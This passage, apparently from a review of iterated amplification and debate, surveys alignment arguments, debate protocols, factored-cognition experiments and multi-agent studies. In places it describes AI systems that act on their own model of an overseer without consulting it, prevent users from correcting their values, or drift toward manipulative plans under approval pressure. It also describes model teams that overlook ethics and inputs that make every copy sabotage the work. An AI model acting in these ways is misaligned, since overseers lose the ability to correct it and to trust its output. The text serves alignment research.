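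Christiano once argued for this with a thought experiment in which you are the AI and your overseer is a superintelligent alien with very different values. He thought you could serve the alien nearly as well as you could serve yourself, by keeping it safe, gathering resources for it and leaving it in control. His critic agreed, but only if you are no cleverer than the alien. If you were cleverer, you might come to trust your own model of its values, decide that consulting the alien was inefficient, and act on the model even though it was subtly and disastrously wrong.

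Christiano answered that you could explain this danger to the alien, which would then prefer you to be cautious. Asking questions takes little effort compared with carrying out a large plan, and he guessed that acting aggressively would be perhaps 1% more productive, probably less. But if the figure were 30%, an agent that stopped to ask would soon fall behind one that didn't, and the third aim would conflict with the second.

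Zelenskiy doubted that formal control would be enough and compared the agent with the genies in Yudkowsky's stories, which grant wishes in ways the wisher never intended. Speed weakens control because people can't review everything. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour and its owner can review 20, the owner can use a right to veto on only 2% of them. The agent has to choose which 20 to show, so it needs a fairly good idea of what the owner would find terrible. A crude idea would probably cover killing people or seizing power, but perhaps not slow changes to a society that its members would come to regret.

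### Can a system stay aligned as its capacity grows?

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, doubted that "aligned" means anything apart from a particular level of capacity. He argued this in *ALBA*, a post about Christiano's training scheme of the same name, which combined amplification with learned rewards. Armstrong thought the scheme was good in practice but had conceptual problems.

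He starts with a reward function r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. A person trains the first agent, an amplified version of that agent sets the reward for the next, and so on. Unless people deliberately look for stranger cases, these rewards will at best approach r. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over. Its overseer fully agrees to the takeover because they share an objective, and the agent then pushes the world into circumstances where r no longer matches what people want.

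Suppose r measures how content people say they are. This works well as long as agents can raise the score only by improving people's lives, but it stops working once an agent can alter their brains. No agent's goal has changed. Armstrong says one could attribute the failure to the last agent, the first agent, or even the person who started the process.

Christiano replied that it was reasonable to question his abstractions, and conceded that his whole approach might well break down there. But he had used "aligned" to describe an agent that does its best to do what people want on every input, however competent it is. An agent has not done its best if it sets r as its successor's goal when people can clearly see that maximising r would harm them.

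One participant in the discussion expected r to usually conflict with human interests in ways nobody would notice until the damage was done. Another thought the core problem was finding out what people really want in exotic circumstances, and asked whether that was any easier than assuming a friendly AI from the start. Christiano said he didn't know what his correspondent really wanted even in everyday situations, but could still try his best to help him get it.

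Christiano then gave the example of a program trained on labelled data, which in a weak sense tries to do what its trainer wants but may fail catastrophically on unfamiliar cases. Armstrong replied that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano considered it a general problem of reliable machine learning, which could occur even with the correct reward function and which researchers could work on separately. Armstrong disagreed, because he saw no need for such a complicated scheme if nothing was wrong with the reward.

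Armstrong's example assumes that the rewards can't improve on what the first person imagined. The participant who admitted that nobody can define "better" disputed this, because amplification is supposed to let each judge consider more consequences than the last. A tree of people evaluating a plan to alter brains could ask whether anyone would consent to it, even if the person at the top had never considered the possibility. A comment in *ALBA* distinguishes being aligned with people's underlying values, which lasts as a system's capacity grows, from being aligned only in the cases its designers envisioned, which may not last.

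Christiano's answer needs the first kind, and he gets it by defining alignment in terms of what the agent is trying to do. This answers the objection that the word loses its meaning, but it doesn't guarantee that a tree of well-meaning people, or a network trained to replace it, is still trying to do the same thing.

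## Can a group solve problems that no member understands?

A car company can build an electric car that no employee could build alone. One team works on the battery and another on the steering, and each team has people who understand its part. Amplification may have to work even when no member of the group understands a part. In his 2016 post, Christiano wrote that the most interesting obstruction was working with concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy of A to understand. He thought the usual approaches to collaboration mostly didn't address this problem.

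### A relativity textbook by people who don't know calculus

In Christiano's example, a group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each member works for one day and has never encountered calculus. There may be no way to teach such a person the theory in that day. The most natural plans fail because they need at least one member who understands it. The understanding would have to be spread over many people, who must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

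Suppose one member has to write a paragraph on curvature. They ask what curvature is, and the definition contains five terms they don't know. The definition of each of those terms contains five more unfamiliar terms, and each of those leads to another five. Learning all 155 terms at ten minutes each would take about 26 hours. Other members can each learn a few terms and answer questions about them, but the writer then has to combine answers they only half understand.

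Some of the work is easier to share. Someone with a list of algebraic rules can check that one line of a derivation follows from the line before. But no such list exists for noticing that a correct paragraph will mislead students or choosing the more illuminating of two correct derivations.

Christiano said only that this sounded like a hard problem. He later guessed that the same leap would take three million years of work in a ten-level tree.

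Any amplification procedure that leads to a good textbook writer also gives copies of H a way to write the textbook together, so if no such way exists, no procedure can succeed. People's failure to find one is weaker evidence, since they may not have tried enough ways of organising the work.

### Inventing Hessian-free optimisation

Yudkowsky gave Christiano a similar challenge in their 2018 exchange. He imagined clever agents who start out knowing only arithmetic and can each get as far as algebra before their day ends. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

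Training adjusts a network's weights w to reduce its error. The gradient g(w) gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and a table of second derivatives, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too many to write out. The method only needs the product of the Hessian with a chosen direction v, and one can approximate this as

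[g(w + εv) − g(w)] / ε,

where ε is a small number. This takes two lists of a million numbers instead of a table of a trillion.

Someone who knows only arithmetic can do the subtraction and division in Hessian-free optimisation if another person supplies the gradients. They would need to know what second derivatives are for to invent the method. Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. A second derivative is like acceleration, but he knew of no similar analogy that would let someone without calculus use the method in a design.

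He suspected that the group could succeed only by running an AI program, step by step, that none of its members understood. He called such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows written rules for replying in Chinese without knowing the language. If the group worked this way, its members' good intentions might not carry over to what it produced, even if the answer was right.

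Christiano replied that they disagreed about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, a question he hoped to settle by experiment. He didn't plan to test Hessian-free optimisation itself, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

Nobody disputes that a large enough group could run such a program, but Yudkowsky doubted that people who understand so little would ever come up with the right one.

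### Judging experts' arguments

Christiano suggested studying how to evaluate experts' arguments quickly, a closely related problem that might be easier to test. In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, an essay from his blog, a layperson with little time has to make a decision in a field they barely know. The experts in that field don't care about the layperson or the truth, and the layperson can only control what the experts are rewarded for. For example, a consumer might ask one finance professional for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whoever is more persuasive. The goal is to reach a decision nearly as good as the one the experts would make if they cared.

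Christiano thought that judging an argument was probably only superficially easier than solving a problem from scratch. A group that can judge arguments can also build them, because its members can propose steps and keep the ones that pass. If one proposal in fifty is sound and the judges never make mistakes, an argument of a hundred steps takes about 5,000 proposals. This doesn't work when nobody proposes the right step, as with the blind spots in repeated sampling. For example, a group that doesn't know calculus might judge every proposal correctly but never propose a step that involves a derivative.

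Christiano thought people could try this in sessions of two to eight hours, with experts who treat it as a game and play to win. He warned that human experts may be too polite or too bad at deception to show how well the method would work with AI systems.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, where two systems argue for different answers and a person judges who won. Beth Barnes, who has tested debate with people, compared it with amplification in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. In her example of choosing a destination, amplification would divide the choice into sub-tasks, while in debate two models would each propose a destination and criticise the other's proposal.

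A debate can settle a question without anyone writing out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this helps: a computation that is short for an AI may become far too long when written in a form people can judge. If every claim rests on ten subclaims, an argument with six levels has a million claims at the bottom. At each level the debaters pick one subclaim to dispute, so after six choices the judge checks only one claim. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class that Hubinger's first result on HCH covers.

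A real debater, unlike a perfect one, may not know which subclaim is false. Barnes and colleagues held debates on physics questions with judges who did well on a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. In 2020 Barnes reported that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

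*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that x is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this is wrong somewhere, but to say where, they would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

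Barnes and colleagues also gave a general recipe that uses only logic. To defend any claim C, the debater picks a statement Q that both sides think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- If Q, then C.
- If "if Q, then C" is true, then C.

The two claims together imply C. "If Q, then C" counts as false here only when Q is true and C is false. Both claims are true if C is true, but if C is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on Q. The debater can then defend each claim the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds, a false C rests on 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

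An honest argument may also be this long. The judge will then find nothing wrong with any claim they check, but about 90% of the time they would find nothing wrong with the dishonest argument either. Amplification has the same problem if someone divides a question into sub-questions that A can't answer reliably. The final answer may be wrong, and it may be impossible to tell without going through the whole tree of sub-questions.

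### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that nobody has to find the false claim. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each is true. The prover then bets that the probability of one subclaim is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and a human judgement settles the last bet.

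Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. Betting that one is too high does no better, so she can't profit from hiding an error that she can't find herself.

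In both parts of the main theorem, d is the number of levels, ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, and η is a small margin the designer chooses.

- **Completeness.** If the prover can answer every subclaim and has an argument with sensitivity at most ρ, she can be honest and expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** Against any prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computation, that limits her average payoff to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus η.

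With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/16, or 0.0625. A prover who gives the right answer 60% of the time gets at most 0.0375 plus η, so training that raises a prover's payoff should favour right answers.

Sensitivity is ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose that two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs every one of 20 steps has a ρ of 20, because each step could fail in a different 1% of cases, and the conclusion would then fail in 20%. With three levels, the guaranteed payoff would be 1/160,000 for this argument, compared with 1/256 for the drug example.

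The derivations in a relativity textbook are more like the 20 steps than like the drug studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use this kind of debate for fuzzier ones. If the prover has only sensitive arguments, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is right. This makes the protocol less useful, but doesn't cause it to reward false answers.

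The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the construction in the proof needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. Real estimators might need much less computation, but the guarantee is only practical for arguments with very few subclaims per claim.

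Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2025. An earlier version had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability, their term for low sensitivity. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as co-authors of the July 2026 version. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem. She pointed out that one could always reject every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty she had raised was how to accept the honest ones.

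### Programming in ten-minute shifts

In 2016, Christiano thought the most worthwhile experiments were ones where A was a person, such as someone thinking for an hour. The research organisation Ought took up this work under the name "factored cognition", which means solving a complex task by dividing it into small tasks that people can do without knowing the whole.

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment run from September to November 2018 with input from Ought. In total, 103 programmers volunteered to work on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. One problem is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes to read the problem and the notes, add to the code, and hand over to someone who hadn't seen any of it.

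The players solved four of the 40 problems. A player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay used 48 hours of work, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many teams had no more time than a single person might have needed. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, so they concluded only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

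The individual attempts are more informative. On one problem, 41 people worked in turn for almost seven hours in total, and the final program still had one wrong line, which set the first digit of a number incorrectly. Finding the error required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes wasn't enough for that.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. They made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. On a problem about primes, for example, the task was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

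A relay is a harder format than Christiano's trees in some ways. The players couldn't ask each other questions, and they usually had to understand the whole problem before they could divide it. In 2019 Ought moved to software called Mosaic, in which each person sees only one sub-task in a tree.

### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

Evans described Ought's next published experiments as a way to learn, using people instead of machine learning, whether amplification and debate are viable. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true.

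An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole argument failed. The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgements.

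| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 69% | 91% | 42% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, so 69% is a modest improvement. The researchers also chose their rules for combining the estimates after seeing the data, and with two other reasonable rules, accuracy fell to 59% and 55%. The results don't establish that dividing the argument into subclaims worked better than showing the quotations directly.

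The judges often disagreed about the same step, and a single bad step can invalidate an argument. The divided arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If a group judges each step correctly 90% of the time, it gets every step of a four-step argument right only 66% of the time. At 80% per step, this falls to 41%.

Some arguments failed because the evidence couldn't be divided. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review; one of them, for instance, was a college graduate. But the clues were spread across the review, and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters. A reviewer may also spend a paragraph describing scenes that make a film seem good without saying that it is, so no single sentence supports the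 claim that they liked it.

Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help, but hadn't tested either. The claims may also have been unusually favourable to the method, because the same employee wrote each claim and its argument and was asked to choose claims that suited a tree of this depth.

### Teams and single models with equal computation

Researchers can use language models to test divided work on many more problems. But a team of agents usually uses more computation than a single model, and a single model also improves if it can think longer or make several attempts. Amplification allows the extra computation, but to learn whether dividing the work helps, researchers have to give the single model the same amount.

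Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one model with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. The teams included a planner with workers that each take one step, and a pair of agents that debate. Every system had the same total number of tokens to think with. The single model was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, where no system reasoned usefully.

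With a budget of 500 tokens, the single model answered 39.0% of questions correctly, the planner's team 37.6% and the debaters 38.0%, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to be an exception on one set, where the planner's team scored 66.0% and the single model 60.0%. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting controls its thinking only loosely, which can favour systems that make several calls.

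They also give a theoretical reason. Let C be everything the single agent has in its context, M the messages that team members pass on, and Y the correct answer. The messages are computed from C, so they can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

An ideal single agent could always write the messages a team would exchange and answer from those. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, though, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly enough. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out the relativity textbook, whose writers have to work together because none of them can absorb the whole context in a day.

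Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies that compare teams with single models. The team had beaten a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the model could make several attempts. In one study, averaged across 14 combinations of models and tests, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five independent answers 74.7%. The vote also took less computation, because the debate began with the same five answers.

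Discussion can make a group less accurate by persuading members with right answers to switch to wrong ones. Suppose that in each round, 20% of the agents who are wrong switch to the right answer and 10% of those who are right switch to a wrong one. If half the agents start out right, one round raises the share who are right to 55%. If 80% start out right, it falls to 76%. In this model, the share always moves towards 20/(20 + 10), or about 67%, so the same discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

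These tests mostly use questions that one model can take in as a whole. There is more reason to use a team when its members have different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example in which three agents each see a different coin flip and must say whether the number of heads is odd. Any two agents together have no information about the answer, but all three can work it out immediately by pooling what they saw.

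However, a group can fail to solve a problem even when its members together have the necessary information. In his own experiment, each agent saw only part of the evidence for a multiple-choice question with four options. Agents who debated failed to use what they could have told each other. They did better than a vote that used less computation, but worse than agents who received irrelevant messages, and worse than random guessing.

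### Which tasks divide well?

Formal verification is one of the clearest successes for divided work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, splitting each proof into subgoals for different agents. It reports that, with GPT-5, continuing one run was better than starting a second, independent run up to about 1,200 model calls when the system divided the work, but only up to about 22 when agents worked in sequence. A likely reason is that a checker can check the proof of each subgoal separately, so an agent can use a proved lemma without knowing how its proof works.

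*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, finds that teams are easiest to justify when their members really differ, for example in permissions, sensors or expertise that others can verify independently. The next player can verify the relay player's prime test in a similar way, because its purpose fits in one sentence and it can be run on a few known primes.

The film reviews and the 41-person bug are harder to divide because the meaning of each part depends on the rest. One remedy is for some people to write summaries for others, as several relay players did. This works if the writer can tell what matters. For the textbook, someone who has never studied calculus would have to decide which facts about curvature the next person needs.

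## Does the stronger policy keep the aims of the weaker one?

A thousand honest clerks could together run a computer program that plans a fraud. Each clerk would read a symbol on a slip of paper, look it up in a rulebook, write down another symbol and hand the slip to another clerk. None of them could know about the fraud, because each would see only one symbol at a time.

In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that good people can operate every part of a machine without making the machine good. He added that letting them break the rules whenever they liked wouldn't help, because they can't tell which changes would prevent harm. Similarly, the person in Searle's Chinese room might send out a restaurant order in Chinese but can't deliberately order a dish they like.

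The objection matters most for groups that solve problems no member understands. People who understand a plan can refuse to carry it out. If a group of one-day workers wrote a textbook on general relativity, none of them could notice that a chapter was subtly misleading.

### Christiano's narrower premise

Christiano agreed that aligned parts can form a misaligned whole, and said his argument had never assumed otherwise. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as training that rewards whatever impresses a judge. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. The clerks' rulebook does not meet these conditions because it contains a harmful optimiser from the start.

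For this to work, the first policy has to be free of harmful optimisation, and no round of amplification or training may introduce it. Someone also has to be able to recognise harmful optimisation, but nobody has a precise definition of it. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes two ways it could arise even if every member of the group is corrigible, which he uses to mean roughly that they are honest, follow the user's instructions and help the user notice and correct mistakes.

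The stronger policy can lose the weaker one's aims through innocent-looking questions. Suppose someone in the tree asks what the user wants, gets back a description V, and then asks which behaviour is best according to V. The answer might include stopping the user from correcting V, since a corrected system would do worse by the original V. Christiano later suggested asking what one should do given that V is one's best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. Someone whose reasoning arrives at "make sure this person can't stop me" should also recognise that as a bad step. But good sense alone may not catch subtler cases, and he expected that people would need a better theory of which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

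The other way is selection. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the approach, imagines a person who runs several copies of A on a problem and stops as soon as one produces a plan they like. The next policy learns from these results, so training favours whatever wins approval fastest. Suppose 1% of plans are manipulative and people are twice as likely to accept them as honest ones. If each round of training doubles the odds, more than half of the plans are manipulative after seven rounds, though nobody intended this. Screening for manipulation also selects for manipulative plans that look honest.

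Another objection in the critique is that "preserving alignment" may not describe a single property. A spam filter may be safe as long as it can't send messages. Each round of amplification gives the policy harder tasks and more options, so it has to be aligned in situations its predecessor never faced. Good behaviour on the old tasks is limited evidence of good behaviour on the new ones, even if alignment is defined by what a system is trying to do, as Christiano defined it in reply to Armstrong.

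### Teams of current models

Researchers have begun to test whether teams of language models keep to their members' standards. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single copies of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, with teams of the same model on 12 business tasks. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. These scenarios came from cases in which US regulators had penalised companies for conduct such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

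The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, the researchers scored ethics from 1 to 7 using Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and the single model scored 2.92 points higher than the teams. This was partly because the single model refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

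In the transcripts, a manager typically divided the work, and agents given narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering ethics. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers on the software team tended to approve work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Unlike the clerks, these agents could have understood the whole plan, but most of them never had to think about it.

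The problem varies by model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed for the consultancy and the sepsis system but stayed the same for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models. Their measure differs from Christiano's definition of alignment, because the teams gave clients more of what the clients had asked for. The experiment therefore shows that a team can lose a standard its members have, not that the team stopped trying to help the client.

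Group size can matter too. Flint et al. (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction between models can magnify individual preferences, create new ones or reverse them, and that these effects do not grow steadily with the number of agents. City St George's notes in *More is different when AI agents work together, study suggests* that the experiments used a minimal coordination task and did not measure departures from human values. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, tests on a tree of ten agents would be weak evidence of how a tree of ten thousand would behave.

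### Lowering the chance of a rare failure

Amplification also has a simpler problem, which arises even if the members nearly always behave well. Suppose A⁺ relies on ten decisions by A, each with an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad decision spoils the result. The chance of failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If a second round relies on ten such results, it fails about 63% of the time. Christiano therefore posed a companion problem, reliability amplification, in which a policy that usually works is used to implement one that works more reliably. He thought his approach would probably fail if either reliability amplification or informed oversight were impossible.

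The simplest method is to ask three independent copies and take the majority answer. If each fails with probability ε, the majority fails only when at least two do, which has probability

3ε² − 2ε³.

For ε = 1%, this is about 0.03%. Ten decisions made this way fail about 0.3% of the time, so voting lowers the failure rate by more than making ten decisions raises it. Together, the two steps turn ε into roughly 30ε², which is an improvement only if ε is below about 1 in 30. Repeating them takes a policy with a 1% failure rate to 0.3% and then to 0.03%, but takes one that starts at 5% to 7% and then to 13%.

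These figures depend on the copies being able to recognise when they agree. Christiano's own procedure is for harder cases, where each copy may suggest something different. Three agents discuss the problem and each propose an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes.

Two or more of the three agents will very rarely be bad at once, so we can focus on the case where exactly one is bad, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the group then chose at random, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, and the overall risk would still be ε. To reduce the risk, the two good agents have to do better than chance at recognising good proposals. Suppose the group picks the bad proposal only one time in ten. The risk per decision falls to 0.3ε, but the total risk over ten decisions is still about 3ε. If three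 such groups vote on each other's choices in the same way, the risk per decision falls to about 0.09ε, and ten decisions then fail slightly less often than one did at the start.

This takes nine agents per decision, and each has less time to think because it also has to judge other proposals. Reliability amplification therefore reduces capability. If a round of amplification adds five points of capability and each of two layers of voting removes one, the net gain is three points. If each layer removes three, the policy ends up one point weaker than before. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that the gains would exceed the losses.

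### When the copies share an error

The calculation for three copies depends heavily on their failures being independent. If A has a 1% chance of failing on each question, enough votes will remove nearly all the failures, but if it always fails on the same 1% of questions, no number of votes will remove any. Voting can even make errors more likely. On a question where each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

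*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance of a situation where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Shared errors that never make voters this unreliable only slow the improvement.

A common way to measure the loss is to convert N correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones,

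N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates, and two estimates by the same model had errors that correlated at 0.906. Thirty copies were therefore worth about 1.1.

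Using different models helps only a limited amount. In the same experiment, estimates by two different models still correlated at 0.591, so by this formula thirty such models would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

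These are errors of knowledge and judgement, whereas Christiano was mainly concerned with a policy that turns against the user. Nobody has shown that failures of that kind correlate as strongly. But copies of one trained network have the same weights, so it would be risky to assume that they fail independently.

### Many good answers, and one clever dissenter

Majority voting works best when there is one right answer for the good copies to agree on. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad answer, where A picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree, there may be no way to get the failure rate below 1%.

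The copies could instead vote on whether a single proposal is acceptable. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers let the model answer a mathematics problem, then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave in or made another mistake 62% of the time. They then had six copies check each final answer and made the model try again unless at least four approved. This reduced the failure rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost.

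More checkers can reduce the failure rate much further. Watts and Sokol prove that it falls exponentially as computation increases, if the checkers are more likely to approve some safe answer than any unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is enormous. An attacker, or a learner trained to win approval, would search for the unsafe answer that checkers are most likely to approve.

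A sequence of decisions is harder still. Suppose three agents propose three different first moves, each as part of its own plan. Once the group picks one, only the agent who proposed it knows how to continue, and if that agent fails, the others can't take over. Christiano therefore wants the agents to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

Voting also relies on the agents being about equally capable. In another of Christiano's examples, two friendly people deliberate with a malicious superintelligence. They might reject its proposal, but it could still persuade them to choose whichever of their own two proposals has a flaw they can't see. If one bad member is enough to cause a failure, a larger group is less safe because it is more likely to contain one.

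### A million steps without an error

None of these problems is serious if each step has one right answer and the copies rarely make the same mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses such a task, the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Ordinary code can easily solve the puzzle, but the language models of the time usually failed with more than five or six disks when they had to write out every move.

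Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a new agent. The agent sees the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it replies with the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

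1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each reply has a 1% chance of being wrong, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without an error, while requiring a lead of four gives about a 99% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks remain practical.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4.1 mini, another small OpenAI model, and a lead of three votes. It solved the puzzle without an error. They also discarded replies that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often meant the model had become confused. Discarding them mainly reduced shared errors. When the researchers accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce. Even with the stricter rules, one step took 18 rounds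 of voting.

This is strong evidence that voting can make very long computations reliable. But the researchers gave the agents the strategy in advance, so the experiment tested only whether they could carry it out. It also couldn't test whether a group keeps its members' aims, because the rules of the puzzle fix the goal.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that tiny tasks could make AI safer, because an agent with a narrow view is easier to control and has less opportunity to collude. In the consultancy experiment, however, narrow tasks led agents to overlook ethics. Both effects could be real, because a narrow view limits what a bad agent can do but can also keep a good agent from noticing ethical problems.

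### Can a trained policy be more reliable than its teacher?

Training may remove some errors without any voting. Suppose an overseer gives a random score between 0 and 1 in 1% of cases. This changes the average reward for any action by at most 0.01, so a learner would still avoid actions that normally score very badly. A learner that copies answers can also avoid picking up random mistakes, because they don't form a pattern that it can learn.

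Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, set out to study this with Christiano's funding and advice. He took the system from the 2018 experiments by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei and made the overseer fail some of the time. In his first tests, with a tiny model on easy tasks, the trained policy became more reliable than the amplified overseer it learned from. He found this encouraging but wrote that he otherwise learned little from the tests and that his own mistakes had made some results useless.

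Möhn meant to find out whether amplification needs a separate step to restore reliability, particularly when training uses rewards. He left alignment research in 2020, while he was still planning the reinforcement learning version. His result fits the argument about random mistakes. It doesn't apply to an overseer that makes the same mistake every time, because the learner would learn that mistake too.

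### Inputs that fool every copy

An attacker can look for an input that makes every copy fail. If an argument would persuade one person to sabotage the group's work, it would also persuade ten copies of that person. Christiano's third problem, security amplification, is to use one policy to build another for which such inputs are much harder to find.

He starts with an artificial example. Suppose A fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows this, so nobody can filter the phrase out. In meta-execution, however, no agent reads the whole input. One agent sees "not", another sees "playing", and a third sees "solitaire". Other agents work with a more abstract description, such as a claim that some person is not doing some activity.

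An agent could still happen to write the phrase in one of its own messages. To make this less likely, the agents can vary their wording at random. An attacker then has to set up a situation in which the agents are likely to write the phrase themselves, rather than just sending it to them. Christiano thinks the method would probably fail if the dangerous phrase were as common as "one more", because A wouldn't have been secure enough to start with.

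He also tried to make the argument more precise by defining the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person who makes up questions at random, in any way that isn't actively malicious, would produce Q. Strange questions are therefore complex. The hope is that every complex question breaks down into simpler ones, and that all sufficiently simple questions are safe.

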